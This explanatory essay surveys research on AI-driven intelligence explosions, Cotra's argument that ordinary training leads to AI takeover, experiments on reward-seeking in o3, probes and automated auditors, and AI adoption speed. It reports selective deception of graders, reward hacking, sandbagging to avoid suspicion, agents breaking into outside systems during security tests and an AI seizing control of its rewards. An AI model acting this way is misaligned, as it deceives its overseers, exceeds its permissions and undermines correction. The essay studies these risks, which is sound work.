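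Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take two, three and four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The threshold is the point where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

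Nobody can yet observe AI doing all the research, so Eth and Davidson looked at how much human research past software improvements had required. They collected these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition, which they considered the most relevant, could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because the figures leave out most gains from better fine-tuning and from entirely new abilities. Then they cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made all this progress while their compute was growing. The final range extends well above and below the threshold.

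*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged results from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, and work that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. In two of the three areas, though, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1.

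The figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which also shows how fragile they are. If compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third, extra labour alone has a third of the effect, and *r* falls below 1. The same data can therefore support either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much compute contributes. Chan and colleagues accept that this problem would bias *r* upwards. They add that counting published authors is a crude measure of research effort and could bias *r* in either direction.

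Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report, are less worried about ideas getting harder to find, which they think might slow progress only slightly. Keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but a company with AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work. This comparison is too generous because the 18-fold increase was spread over decades of progress, and a company progressing ten times as fast would need its next 18-fold increase ten times as soon.

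### Could AI researchers run short of experiments?

Millions of automated researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. If careful thought can replace most experiments, adding researchers keeps speeding up progress, but a company with fixed compute soon gains almost nothing from more researchers if every good idea needs a large experiment.

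Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies switch between labour and compute when their relative prices change. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only λ to exceed β. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

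Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and each of those became more expensive as models grew, so companies might have bought more compute just to keep running the same number. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that labour can't replace experiments at all.

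Neither figure should change a forecast much, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did, and Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the second result badly wrong.

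Forethought describes several ways to work around a shortage of compute. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Automated researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

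These would help, but perhaps only for a while. If the same software gains make the leading model more capable, an experiment close to its size takes the same share of the company's chips as before. A company that learns to run experiments at a thousandth of full size can run 1,000 times as many, but it gets that benefit only once. The number keeps growing only if AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that, if labour and experiments are complements, acceleration would last only until compute ran short, and that nobody has a good estimate of when that would be.

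### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can match one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

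Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each chip on those tasks. Runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how poorly one task substitutes for another, automating half of all tasks can raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises that limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

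An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency improvements. Using recent trends, including METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with both ranges extending below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations overall, but the share rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency improvement to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ tenfold.

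The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% isn't an overall probability, and adding those limits could only lower it. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, but most public measures of AI progress, including time horizons and the ECI, track capability. They could therefore keep rising without showing whether an explosion was possible.

### Retraining and scale

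A company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it, and the largest training runs take three months or more. The standard model of runaway progress leaves out this delay and assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, and growth can't become infinite by any given date.

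Progress can still be extremely fast even if each generation has to be retrained. Suppose a measure of ability starts at 2, each new generation squares it, and each generation takes three months. Over a year it rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Ord concludes that a successful feedback loop would by default produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite. Retraining time is therefore a good objection to a literal singularity but a weaker one to a dangerous acceleration.

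Companies could also shorten the loop. In Forethought's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the previous training time. It could also improve an existing model without repeating pretraining, by fine-tuning it or improving the software around it. Ord expects the time per generation to stop falling eventually. Where it stops matters because weekly generations would leave people far less time to react than quarterly ones.

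A related objection is that some algorithms only work well at large scale. The transformer gives large gains in models trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains in models trained with little. Pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, according to one set of estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In the past, each increase in compute made new discoveries easy to find. Researchers with fixed compute would have to keep searching at a scale they had already explored, so the difficulty of finding ideas might rise faster than historical estimates of β suggest. This objection is weaker if compute keeps growing, as it will for at least a few years, but compute would grow much more slowly than the AI workforce.

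### Research that is hard to judge

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others. A program can easily check whether a change makes a model run faster by timing it, but judging a new architecture may take an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to produce "growth spurts". Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can optimise. Even if AI makes those steps free, training still costs half as much as before, and optimising them further brings no more savings. During the spurt, the data could look just like the start of runaway progress.

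Progress could also accelerate only in narrow skills. The loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, and that AI might not improve as quickly at medicine, management or law. A company could then have AI that is extraordinary at software engineering and mathematics long before it had a superintelligence in the sense AI 2027 uses.

Genewein and colleagues add that a self-improving system needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. In an automated company, cheating like this could raise every benchmark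 score while the models got no better at research. AI can help write and check tests, but Genewein and colleagues say that testing general ability beyond the human level is an unsolved problem.

This seems a stronger objection than retraining time, because neither more labour nor more compute would obviously solve it. It is also the hardest to model, and none of the estimates of *r* include it.

### What METR's findings change

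Davidson reconsidered both claims in *Updates from METR report* (2026), a week after METR's assessment of Anthropic. He now expects full automation much sooner, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately. To work out how much to raise it, he divided the feedback loop into three links.

| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after METR's report |
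|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces better models | A little stronger |

The evidence is clearest on labour, since a moderate rise in ECI scores came with a large rise in how much useful research work AI could do.

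On total effort, Davidson argues that the findings rule out the strongest form of the compute objection. If experiments were already the limit, faster labour should have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled in speed. He had always thought compute was more likely to become a bottleneck later, and the findings don't contradict that. They also provide little evidence about algorithms that need larger scale, although METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks.

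He assumes that only labour accelerated. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli has argued that Anthropic probably also increased its compute for experiments. If so, labour and experiments both grew, and the doubling is not evidence that more labour can speed up progress without more experiments.

Davidson's reasoning about the last link applies even to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Progress has become faster, so at least one link must be stronger than forecasters thought. If AI contributed little labour, then ordinary research effort must produce more progress than expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up new easy gains.

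Cunningham and colleagues had tried to measure the whole loop in September. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the uplift engineers reported. The leading score was gaining 15 points a year, which would multiply research productivity by 3.6 at 9% per point and by 8.1 at 15%, so the loop was well short of the threshold. They also found that the productivity gain per point was rising, and they published before METR's assessment.

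Davidson concludes that the evidence "could go either way" and says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. This is a fair reading because METR measured one company for about a year while its compute was growing, and the disagreement is mostly about what happens after several more doublings if compute doesn't keep up.

### How soon could superintelligence follow?

Progress would jump when AI first took over all the research, whether or not it then kept accelerating. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research, so the same chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

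Forecasters give quite different speeds for what comes next, largely because they assume different things about the loop.

| Forecast | Assumption | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Events unfold as in the story | Superintelligence nine months after AI automates coding |
| Lifland and colleagues, using a simple model of Davidson's | Software alone can sustain an explosion | Superintelligence about a year after November 2026 |
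| Cotra | The acceleration METR found keeps compounding | Superintelligence within a year of November 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | Returns stay at past levels and nothing else limits progress | Progress ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation |
| Davidson | No explosion | Progress two to three times as fast |

Cotra calls her figure a naive extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues do seem to expect a short gap, since they think there is a roughly even chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

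The standard model doesn't measure intelligence. Ord points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which a company can run ever more researchers of the same quality. Nobody knows how many doublings of *A* would amount to superintelligence, so all the dates for superintelligence need an extra assumption. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

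Progress could be fast even as it fizzles out. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence is ten years of progress beyond the first fully automated research, measured at the pace before automation. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, an explosion would cover that distance in about 19 months. Steady progress at two to three times the old pace would take between about 3.3 and 5 years. If the distance were 30 years instead, the explosion would take hardly any longer, while the steady pace would take 10 to 15 years. Forecasters therefore need an explosion to justify an early date only if they think superintelligence is far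 beyond automated research.

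## Why do some forecasters expect the default path to end in loss of control?

Rapid progress would be most dangerous if it produced AI with aims its developers didn't intend and left them unable to correct it. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that ordinary training would probably have both results. Christiano's stories and the race ending of AI 2027 end similarly, but Cotra tried to show why each step follows from how companies train their models.

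### Three assumptions

Cotra concluded that a takeover, meaning a coup or uprising by AI systems, was more likely than not if three things were true:

- **Racing forward.** Companies train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- **Training scales far.** Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Developers use reinforcement learning to train one large model on many kinds of work, with rewards from human judges and automatic scores. Larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself.
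- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or a model that deletes a customer's files, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She found the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two to work out what would happen without special precautions, and didn't claim they were true. Her conclusion is therefore a conditional forecast, and evidence that companies take more care than she assumed doesn't refute it.

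The second assumption has held up well so far, since developers still train models in much this way, although programs now supply more of the rewards. "Racing forward" is slightly too strong a description, because leading companies delayed some work by weeks or months in late 2026, but none has promised to stop short of dangerous capabilities.

### From good marks to a coup

In Cotra's story, Magma, an imaginary company that also appears in Karnofsky's nearcast, trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then to earn rewards on a wide range of tasks. Magma rewards honesty and helpfulness. When its staff catch Alex misbehaving, they penalise the behaviour and test again, until they can't devise a test that reveals a problem.

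Alex comes to understand its situation because its training contains many clues about it. Magma also wants Alex to do AI research, which requires knowing how companies train models like Alex. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

Alex then learns that it sometimes scores higher by pleasing its judges than by being honest. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes around the Sun. Modern judges have blind spots too, and Alex could also focus on the parts of a job that they notice. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

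Penalties for deception don't necessarily make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks worth one point each, and on ten of them the judges would mark the honest answer wrong. An honest model scores 990. A model that deceives the judges on all ten, gets caught twice and loses five points each time scores 990 + 8 − 10 = 988, slightly less than the honest model. But a model that can tell which two answers Magma will check, and is honest on those, scores 998. The more Alex understands, the more often it can deceive selectively like this. If Magma removed every case in which deception raises the score, an honest model and one that deceives only when it helps would score the same, and training would not favor either.

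Alex's good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once people can't correct it. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including research on Alex. Its staff soon understand as little as someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries, so they reward crude signs of success such as profit. Eventually the copies are powerful enough that they can expect more reward from seizing control of their rewards than from doing what people want. If they only edited the reward records, people would change them back, so the copies would have to make sure that nobody could.

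Cotra stresses that Alex would be correctly applying what it learned to a new setting. Larger models usually cope better with new settings, so scaling would make this problem worse.

### What if Alex wants something else?

Alex, Cotra's hypothetical AI, might not care about reward at all. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they ended up wanting company, money and prestige. Cotra thinks Alex could likewise develop motives only indirectly related to reward, but she expects it to seek control anyway, because almost any motive would be easier to pursue if nobody could retrain it.

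She considers it possible, but not likely, that Alex would sincerely want to help people. Even then, Alex would have had to flatter and mislead its judges to get top marks, so training would have weakened either its wish to help or the effect of that wish on its behaviour. She also expects ordinary moral scruples to be too weak to stop Alex from rebelling, since people under the complete control of a group that didn't share their values could rebel without being psychopaths.

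Magma might not be safe even if Alex attempted a coup and failed. The obvious response would be to penalise all the behaviour that led up to the attempt, but that would train Alex to wait until a coup was sure to succeed.

The weakest part of Cotra's argument is the claim that almost any motive leads to a takeover. A model whose only goal is to finish its present task, or to score well in the next hour, gains little from a takeover and risks a lot by attempting one. The argument requires Alex's aims to be ambitious and long-lasting. Cotra assumes that Magma trains Alex to make long-term plans, but a model could learn to plan years ahead for an employer without having long-term aims of its own.

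### How much of a model's aims can researchers read?

Cotra's argument would fail if Magma, the developer in her story, could inspect its model, Alex, and determine its aims. Developers can't do this, so they judge a model by its behaviour, and in the story an honest Alex and a scheming one behave alike for as long as people are in charge. More compute makes the model better at the training game without making its aims any easier to see.

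Researchers can interpret much more of a model's internal activity in 2026 than they could when Cotra wrote. One method compares that activity on examples with and without some trait, such as flattery. Researchers can then use the difference to track the trait, or to strengthen or weaken it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, notes that this gives some control over a trait without fully explaining the model's concept of it. Researchers have also trained "activation oracles", language models that describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words.

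Developers already use simpler detectors, called probes, on their leading models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports some of Anthropic's results. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own writing had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

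*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined the neurons of one open model and found that about 90% seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Most researchers had expected much more mixing. If he is right, understanding a whole network may be far more practical than they thought, but this is still a working hypothesis.

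None of these tools can list a model's aims. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and detecting that a model is reasoning about its grader doesn't show what it would do if no grader could punish it. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe fired, training might produce the same reasoning in a form the probe missed. The tools can catch some of the dangerous reasoning Cotra described, but they can't yet show that a model is free of it.

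### Do real models learn to please the grader?

People often confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking, two ways in which training can go wrong. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as doing something the designers didn't intend that earns a high reward. A well-known example is the boat in a video game that went round in circles collecting points, even though the program steering it had no concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it, which can produce good behaviour. For example, a model might decide not to cheat on a software test only because it expects to get caught.

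Reward-seeking is the one Cotra's argument needs, and it is hard to measure, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and his co-authors, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed instead of telling them anything in a prompt:

1. They wrote thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which a model's grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite.
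2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader.

The researchers set two authorities against each other because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. To check the method, they also built models to favour the grader, the developer or the user. The method usually identified whom a model favoured, though it did badly on some tests of the model built to favour the user.

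They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
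|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would score well, and much less honest otherwise. Training had made its honesty depend on what it thought the grader would reward, much as Cotra predicted. A second task, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed, showed a similar pattern.

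The same trend appeared in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

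These results come from one company's training run, and customers never used these versions of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference may be due to o3's longer training or to something else about the model. So far, the evidence shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

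Learning to cheat can strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards what the grader prefers. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models placed in four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

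Researchers disagree about whether cheating leads to anything worse. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained models to cheat. The models sought reward more often, and one frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but they didn't become flagrantly misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some wider misalignment in other open models, including a few egregious cases.

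### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training reinforces a habit that works on one kind of task only through tasks of that kind, but any task can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this idea, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if training was varied enough.

As a simpler example, suppose a model is at first 1,000 times more likely to use a habit suited to the task than to seek reward by thinking about the grader. Each training step strengthens whichever habit it exercises by 1%, and the 1,000 steps are split equally between the kinds of task. A habit suited to one kind of task gains only from that kind's share of the steps, while reward-seeking gains from all of them.

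| Kinds of task | Growth of each task's own habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to the habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | 7.7 |
| 100 | 1.1-fold | 21,000-fold | 19 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a more general mathematical description of how training makes a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

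Developers vary the training tasks to make models more generally capable, but this variety also favors strategies that work across many tasks over narrow habits. Seeking whatever the grader rewards is one such strategy, and doing what the user wants is another. Which one the model learns depends on how often the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Better grading should therefore help, as long as developers can find the grader's mistakes before the model does.

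### What the 2026 security incidents add

The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened in July 2026, and by September Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also broken into real outside systems during security tests. These incidents are the closest thing so far to the kind of warning sign Cotra described.

METR investigated the OpenAI case and found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, which closely resembles reward-seeking. Anthropic reviewed four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found that its models had too readily dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

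Alex, by contrast, hides its intentions until it can win. The incidents support Cotra's claim that models will knowingly or carelessly cross lines for the sake of a task or a score, but are little evidence that any model has a secret long-term plan. Concealment does happen on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of answers it wasn't supposed to see, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

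Some critics blame the companies rather than the models. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) describes a choice between seeing the incidents as a sign of dangerous AI and as a sign of slapdash, incompetent testing. Both can be true, since poor isolation explains how the models reached real systems but not why they attacked them.

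Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that today's models are coherent long-term schemers. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he says they mostly seek reward and graders' approval. He adds that a model with a real long-term aim could behave the same way, and that telling the two apart will matter more as companies train models on much longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly calls current misalignment "somewhat incoherent", though increasingly centred on doing well in training and tests.

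### Must a reward become a goal?

The researcher Alex Turner gave the best-known objection to this part of the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computation came before it. The model doesn't receive it the way a person receives a prize, and need not have any concept of it. A model rewarded for solving puzzles may come to care about puzzles, or may not care about anything in a meaningful sense. So working out what would maximise reward tells us little about what a trained model wants.

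Turner is right that nothing forces a model to value reward, and the Olmo result fits his view. However, the o3 results show that a model can come to track its grader. They don't show whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because Højmark and his co-authors count both as reward-seeking.

Cotra's argument also holds if Turner is right, since she expects a model with other unintended motives to seek control too. But it then depends more on her claim that nearly all such motives are dangerous. If training produces a loose collection of habits, including honesty and a dislike of hurting people, those habits might stay intact enough to keep the model safe after deployment.

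### Are models easy to steer?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *AI is easy to control* (2023), put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. They pointed out that developers have far more power over a model than parents have over a child. They called models "white boxes" because developers can change any parameter, replay the same situation thousands of times, and use a training program that adjusts the whole network directly. The training program may be able to improve the network even if developers with this access don't understand it.

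Recent experiments give them some support. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, science and other subjects. The models also improved on alignment tests that didn't resemble their training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got the same result with their own data on one open model, which also became harder to push into a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough and that the newer models had less room to improve.

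Some people who worry about later models still think present ones have turned out well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of his favourite Claude model or those of an average person.

Cotra had expected models to look steerable. A model that plays the training game also becomes more polite, honest and helpful when developers reward those traits, so steerability is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

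But if every reassuring result also fits the pessimistic theory, that theory becomes difficult to test. Cotra acknowledged this problem and said both sides might go on citing the same evidence for years. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader can help because the two theories predict different results. Running them on models that have completed all their safety training would test Belrose and Pope's view much better than another set of good scores would.

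### Would gradual progress give people time?

In Cotra's story, AI goes abruptly from a laboratory to millions of superhuman copies, though she said at the time that she expected slower progress. With gradual progress, models too weak to succeed would probably misbehave first. People could learn from these failures and use well-understood models to monitor newer ones. Cotra replies that penalising models for failed attempts would teach them to wait until they could succeed, but this assumes that Magma, the company in her story, does nothing except penalise them. A company could instead stop, as OpenAI did after the July break-in, study the model that misbehaved, and change how it trains the next one.

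An AI that isn't sure of winning might also accept a deal. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its chance of success is 10%, it should prefer any guaranteed offer worth more than 10, perhaps a promise that its developers will preserve it and devote some resources to what it wants. If its chance rises to 60%, the offer has to be worth more than 60, so a smaller offer is enough early on. The AI would also have to trust people to keep their word once they have the power to break it.

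Both forms of correction take time, so this objection is strongest if progress stays near its present pace. If automated research compresses several years of progress into one, companies might build several generations of models before they understand the failures of the first.

### Is safety effort still naive?

By late 2026, leading companies had outside evaluators and safety delays, and were doing much more than Magma does. Rosu and Wang explain in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that developers increasingly use automated auditors before a release, which are language models that question a new model in many scenarios and look for hidden bad behaviour.

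The auditors have serious weaknesses. They often create unrealistic scenarios, and they mostly fail against models trained to resist them. In Rosu and Wang's first two attempts to train a better auditor, the auditor earned its reward by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established, which is the kind of failure auditors are supposed to detect. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked much better.

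Cotra's definition of naive effort also covers any programme that tests behaviour and trains away whatever the tests find, however much a company spends on it. Most auditing fits this definition. Researchers go further when they use probes and experiments on beliefs to try to find out why a model behaves well. Her third assumption no longer describes the leading companies, but they still depend mostly on the methods she thought would fail.

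Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett made a stronger case in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). They expect disaster even with significant countermeasures, because of what very useful AI would have to be like. They consider an AI that can do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project:

1. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers have to specify the result they want. The AI must pursue that result persistently and find ways round obstacles nobody foresaw.
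2. It has to learn new facts and skills as it works, so the AI that finishes the project will differ from the one its developers tested.
3. Training that looks only at behaviour leaves much about the AI's goals undetermined, and those details start to matter when it gains new options.
4. People would find it hard to supervise such an AI closely without losing most of its usefulness. They therefore couldn't count on it to do safety research both quickly and safely.

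This version relies on its first step, that hard science requires an AI that pursues outcomes persistently. It doesn't require a naive company or an AI that cares about reward. AI has since proved major theorems without any clear sign of lasting goals of its own, which counts somewhat against Gillen and Barnett. But a proof is a single well-defined task that doesn't change while the AI works. Perhaps many AIs with narrow, short-lived tasks could also do a project lasting years, with people or ordinary software managing the plan. If so, companies could get most of the benefits without building the kind of AI that Gillen and Barnett fear, though a company in a race would still be tempted to let AI manage the plan too.

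## How fast would AGI change the economy and institutions?

An AI takeover would change the world whether or not anyone wanted it to. Most other effects of AGI depend on people and organisations using it, which could take much longer than building it. For example, labour can't be fully automated until employers deploy capable machines, and AI researchers in a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues expected full automation to come decades after such machines were built.

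### Why adoption might be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to spread about as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

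"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and adoption. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is adoption.

Different factors limit the speed of invention, innovation and adoption. Invention can slow down when researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each version had to collect data for the next on real roads, where developers couldn't safely run millions of trials overnight. Adoption takes time because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative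 AI, but Narayanan noted in slides for the World Bank that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Caution is often justified. The hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Slow adoption also gives people time to build in controls. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so organisations and policymakers can set conditions at that point. They also argued that many limits on an AI's power are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly.

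### What changed by November 2026

In the same restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had barely discussed AI improving itself because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. They accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

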